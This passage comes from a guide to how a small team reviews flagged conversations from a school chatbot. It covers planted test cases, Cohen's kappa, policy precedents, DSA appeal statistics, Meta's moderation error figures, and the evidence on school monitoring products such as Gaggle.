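| Double review | 76 | Reviewers come to share the same mistakes |
| Meeting to settle disagreements | 18 | One person's view always wins |
| Policy text with versions and precedents | 5 | The text outgrows everyone's memory |
| Appeals | 4 | Users don't know they can appeal |
| Feeding decisions back into detectors | 3 | The detector learns the reviewers' mistakes |

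The plan for the team's 720 weekly readings already includes the 76 second readings and 36 practice cases. The team can replace 24 of those practice cases with known-answer cases. The other four practices need 30 more readings a week, which the team could free up by reading the 40 conversations with worsening moods only one week in four.

### Known-answer cases

A known-answer case is a test with an agreed correct decision, which the software adds to the queue without telling reviewers. In a team of three, each reviewer could prepare two cases a week for their colleagues by rewriting old cases with new names and details. Each reviewer then answers four, and preparing all six takes about an hour. Half of the cases should be serious. The software should reveal that a case is a test as soon as someone presses the escalation button, so that nobody phones a parent about an invented pupil.

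After 12 weeks, each reviewer has answered only 48 cases, 24 of them serious. A reviewer who recognised 22 of those 24 scored 92%, but the true rate could be from about 73% to 99%, so a manager can't use these scores to rank three people. The team's combined score of 66 out of 72 gives a range of about 83% to 96%, which is narrow enough to reveal a serious decline.

Inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity in the breast screening research described earlier, so a team should expect these cases to measure reviewers' accuracy more than improve it. Their usefulness also depends on who set the correct answers. Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it judges new AI systems against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers. A team of three may have nobody with that much experience of mania or planned violence, and should ask an outside expert to check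 the answers for those cases.

A bank of 48 known-answer cases lasts each reviewer 12 weeks before they repeat, and after that a reviewer may answer correctly only because they remember the case. Reviewers also learn to recognize tests by signs such as an account with no history, and give the answer they think the team expects. If a reviewer gets 95% of the known-answer cases right but colleagues disagree with a fifth of their ordinary decisions, the tests are probably too easy to spot.

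### Double review and Cohen's kappa

In double review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's decision. The share of cases on which they agree can look impressive when problems are rare. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 cases, and each marks ten as serious:

| | Second reviewer: serious | Second reviewer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: serious | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 5 | 85 |

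They agree on 90% of cases. But if each had marked 10% at random, both would have said "serious" 1% of the time and "harmless" 81% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure reflects a real weakness, because the two reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 cases that at least one of them called serious.

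The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed 71 to 77% of the time, well below 90%, but their kappa depends on how many replies they found undesirable. If they found half undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and their kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, similar to the two reviewers' kappa or better. If they found a fifth undesirable, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" but published neither a kappa nor the share of undesirable replies. Both ranges are well below 0.8, which is too high a target for a small team making delicate judgements about mental health.

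Kappa also changes with the mix of cases. Two reviewers who agree on 90% of cases have a kappa of 0.80 if each calls half the cases serious, but 0.44 if each calls 10% serious. A new detector threshold can therefore change kappa even if the reviewers judge cases as they did before. On 100 cases, a kappa of 0.44 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.33. The example team should calculate kappa every few months and focus each week on the disagreements.

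Reviewers can agree more often while becoming less accurate. Three people who share an office pick up one another's habits, and double review won't catch the problem if all three start to define harassment more broadly, as can happen when real cases become rare. Twice a year, the team could ask an outsider, such as the child protection lead at another school, to judge 30 redacted cases the team has already decided.

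### Settling disagreements

If the reviewers agree on 90% of the 76 cases that two of them read each week, they will have about eight disagreements, which they can discuss in half an hour. The third reviewer should decide each case before the meeting, and the least experienced person should speak first. Cases of possible danger to life can't wait for the meeting.

The group should determine why the two reviewers disagreed as well as who was right. Gao and colleagues describe a similar step at Pinterest, where software sorts missed items by cause, such as a poorly calibrated score, a model that misread the item or an ambiguous policy. Suppose two reviewers disagree about a pupil's poem about disappearing. If one of them never opened the turn in which the pupil pasted the teacher's assignment, the team should change the screen. If both read it and still disagree, the team should add a sentence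 about poems to the policy.

The case for these meetings rests more on custom than on trials. They are easy to cancel in a busy week, and a confident senior reviewer can use them to announce decisions instead of discussing them. It is a warning sign when the team repeats an argument it has already settled, which usually means nobody wrote down the result.

### Policy text with versions and precedents

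Every version of the policy needs a number and a date, and the decision form should record the version automatically. Each rule needs at least two worked precedents, one where the rule applies and one where it doesn't. For the rule on danger to life, the bicycle and *Macbeth* conversations would do, with the details changed to protect the pupils.

Without this record, a team can mistake a change in its own rules for a change in its users' behaviour. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the same explanation for an apparent rise on Instagram at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views going to nudity and sexual activity. A small team can measure the effect of a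 rule change by having reviewers decide 40 old cases again under the new rule.

A decision is hard to check later if the reviewer didn't record which rule it was based on. Large platforms have to send the European Union a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier research that found platforms mostly gave a breach of their terms of service as the reason, without saying which provision.

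Written guidelines become harder to use as they grow. Adding one precedent a week makes 52 in a year, more than anyone can keep in mind while deciding a case in five minutes. The team could allow six precedents for each type of problem, so that adding a seventh means removing one. It can also delete rules that no decision has cited for a year, except those about rare and grave dangers.

### What appeals reveal

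Appeals help a team find mistakes it would otherwise miss. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the case before seeing that reviewer's reasons, then record the cause of any mistake.

Platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures since the law took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses official reports for the second half of 2025 to calculate a rate of 39.1% across the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. TikTok reversed 46.2%, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%.

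These are not error rates, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose two services each ban 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and decide every appeal correctly:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 50 | 50 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 45 | 270 |
| Appeals that succeed | 53% | 16% |

Both services were wrong 10% of the time, but Service A looks more than three times worse. YouTube's low rate may mean that it makes few mistakes or that it receives many hopeless appeals. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in those six months, which fits the second explanation, but it may also just be strict with people who complain.

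Bodies independent of the platforms also hear disputes. The Commission reports that they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. For the next six months, Maynard puts the rate at 85.5% of 7,770 decisions across all the very large platforms. So few users take a dispute this far that neither figure is much evidence about ordinary decisions.

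The underlying reports have problems too. Trujillo and colleagues checked the first ones to use the EU's common format and found faults in the formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness of data from all eight social media platforms they examined. X took a median of 30.9 days to submit a statement of reasons. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The European Commission also requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated moderation, but small differences between platforms mean little when the data are this uneven.

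Appeals reveal only the mistakes that users object to, such as a wrongful ban. Nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a suicidal user's goodbye message. Appeal counts are also misleading if users don't know how to appeal, because a drop in appeals can then look like an improvement in decisions. A team should put the appeal link in every notice and track the share of users who use it.

### Feeding decisions back into detectors

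A team can use reviewers' decisions to find where its detector goes wrong. Once a month, someone can read the reasons for dismissal and adjust the detector's prompt, keywords or threshold. The team should then test the old and new versions on the same set of labelled conversations, none of which were used to make the adjustment. If the new version does better, the team can run it alongside the old one, without acting on its output, before switching. Pinterest ran its second-stage model this way for three weeks.

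Detectors seem to get worse without this work. In Pinterest's six-month comparison, a model without updates missed an average of 21.7% of bad items, compared with 13.3% with the best monthly updates. Pinterest's model judges the quality of images and text, so the rate of decline may differ for chatbot conversations.

If reviewers wrongly dismiss cheerful users in a manic state, the next version of the detector, trained on those decisions, will learn not to flag such users, and reviewers will see no new cases that could correct the mistake. The main protection is to review random samples of dismissed and unflagged conversations. Someone should also reread surprising decisions before using them. When Gao and colleagues checked explanations that a model had written for human labels, 44% of the faulty explanations appeared to result from noise in the labels.

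### Meta's attempt to make fewer mistakes

Meta ran the largest published test of requiring more confirmation before removing content. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It then raised the thresholds for its automated systems, switched off some that made too many errors, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis.

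A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing less content. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 with 75, its error rate is still 15%. Meta did act on less content in a range of policy areas, so the share of removals that were correct is a better measure than the number of mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts that share at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. The 2024 estimate implied 80 to 90%, so the newer figures suggest a modest improvement if the methods are comparable.

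Some harmful content also got through. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, partly because of the work to reduce mistakes. Meta blamed the same work for a further rise in the next quarter. Because the company changed several things at once, the effect of extra review can't be separated from that of higher thresholds. But the pattern fits the calculation for two reviewers, where requiring both to agree prevents needless action but misses more real cases. A chatbot team should ask for a second confirmation before a permanent ban, but should never wait for one before showing someone a crisis line.

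Meta has since begun moving more decisions from reviewers to AI. In its early tests, AI caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People still make the final decision on appeals against losing an account and handle required reports to the police. By mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, a drop Meta credits to language models. These figures may not be comparable, because Meta had said in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence.

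Software can also make many mistakes quickly. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of items Meta wrongly removed. A chatbot team that lets a model make decisions needs a daily count of those decisions and a quick way to reverse a batch of them.

### Schools that monitor pupils' writing

The closest field evidence on how small teams review flagged text comes from American schools. Thousands of school districts use products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon, which scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices and alert staff to signs of self-harm or violence. These products scan private messages and documents as well as schoolwork, which is more than a homework chatbot receives, but the pupils and the shortage of staff are similar.

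In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 caused by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Slightly more than a third therefore deserved attention, compared with 28% in the running example after the second-stage check.

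At five minutes each, Lawrence's alerts would take little more than two hours a week to read, but responding takes far longer. The director of counselling in Neosho, Missouri, told the New York Times that sorting and answering alerts took about a quarter of his working hours and a third of other counsellors' time, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). In a 40-hour week, that is about 10 hours for him and 13 for each of the other counsellors. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from pupils researching suicide for a class. The example team's 23 hours a week cover only reading, so it should expect calls and follow-up to take many more hours.

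Some alerts have identified pupils in serious danger. NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes the Times on a girl who told a friend at night that she planned an overdose. The school's head counsellor received an alert and passed it to the police. By the time an officer reached the girl, she had taken about 15 pills and needed to go to hospital. K-12 Dive reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, heard of pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom their schools' other programmes would not have detected. Lawrence officials say the software found dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

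The harms often came from what adults did after an alert:

- In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, made after friends had teased her about her tan. She was strip-searched and spent a night in a cell, her mother says. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence at once, which leaves little room for context.
- Police woke a 16-year-old and her family in the middle of the night because of a poem she had written years earlier.
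- Nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. A lawyer who works on such cases says many children remember the experience as traumatic.
- Vancouver Public Schools in Washington state accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive pupil documents that had no password, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. At least six pupils had potentially been outed to school staff.

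A lawsuit in Lawrence alleges that the monitoring software Gaggle often intercepted pupils' messages asking for help before they reached a teacher or counsellor (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, 2025). The district later replaced Gaggle with other monitoring software without a board vote (Lawrence Journal-World, *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*, 2025).

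Nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh these harms. No independent study has shown that monitoring reduces suicide or violence. Researchers who interviewed school staff and parents wrote in Time that no study had followed up flagged pupils to see which ones were at risk, or looked for at-risk pupils the software missed. They also found that many schools send alerts straight to the police at weekends and in holidays, when no staff are there to read them.

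Neosho's record looks like stronger evidence, but the software may not explain it. According to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, the district averaged two pupil suicides a year before it adopted the software and then had none for four years, and the company credits its product. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, chance alone would produce four years without a suicide about once in 3,000 times. But a district is more likely to buy monitoring after an unusually bad period, companies publicise their best results, and other support for pupils may have changed.

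*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that checks with the pupil before involving the school. The bot says it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a serious problem, the bot offers a hotline and a safety plan, and the system notifies school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours. This probably stops many false alarms from reaching teachers, but a frightened pupil may deny a real danger, and a day is too long to wait in a case like the bicycle conversation.

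### When one of three reviewers leaves

If each of three reviewers has a one-in-four chance of leaving in any year, there is a 58% chance that at least one leaves within a year and an 18% chance that all three are still there after two years.

The two remaining reviewers can read 480 cases a week, enough for the 276 in the queue. After the six practices and the follow-ups on planted tests, they have about 90 readings left for random samples, instead of 290. Each person's share of out-of-hours alerts rises from about five a week to seven. With no third reviewer to settle disagreements, the more cautious decision should stand when someone may be in danger. The experiment with hidden AI suggestions has to stop because it needs two reviewers who did not handle the case.

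When a reviewer is away, their knowledge can be harder to replace than their reading time. They may be the only one who knows why a keyword rule is off, which accounts belong to testers or how to change the phone rota. Every task should have two named people who can do it. To test this, each reviewer can take a full week off, unreachable, while the others write down whatever they couldn't do.

A newcomer can start by reviewing 60 old cases that have agreed answers, which takes about five hours and introduces the precedents. For the next month, a colleague should read every case the newcomer decides, about 92 a week. This will take most of the time for sampling, so the team should plan for a month of weaker estimates each time it hires.

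If a second reviewer falls ill before the replacement is ready, the remaining reviewer can read only 240 cases a week, and the queue grows by 36 cases a week. Double review stops, and the same person is on call every night. A reserve reader, such as the school nurse, can step in, but only with recent practice. Practicing on ten cases a month would take less than an hour.
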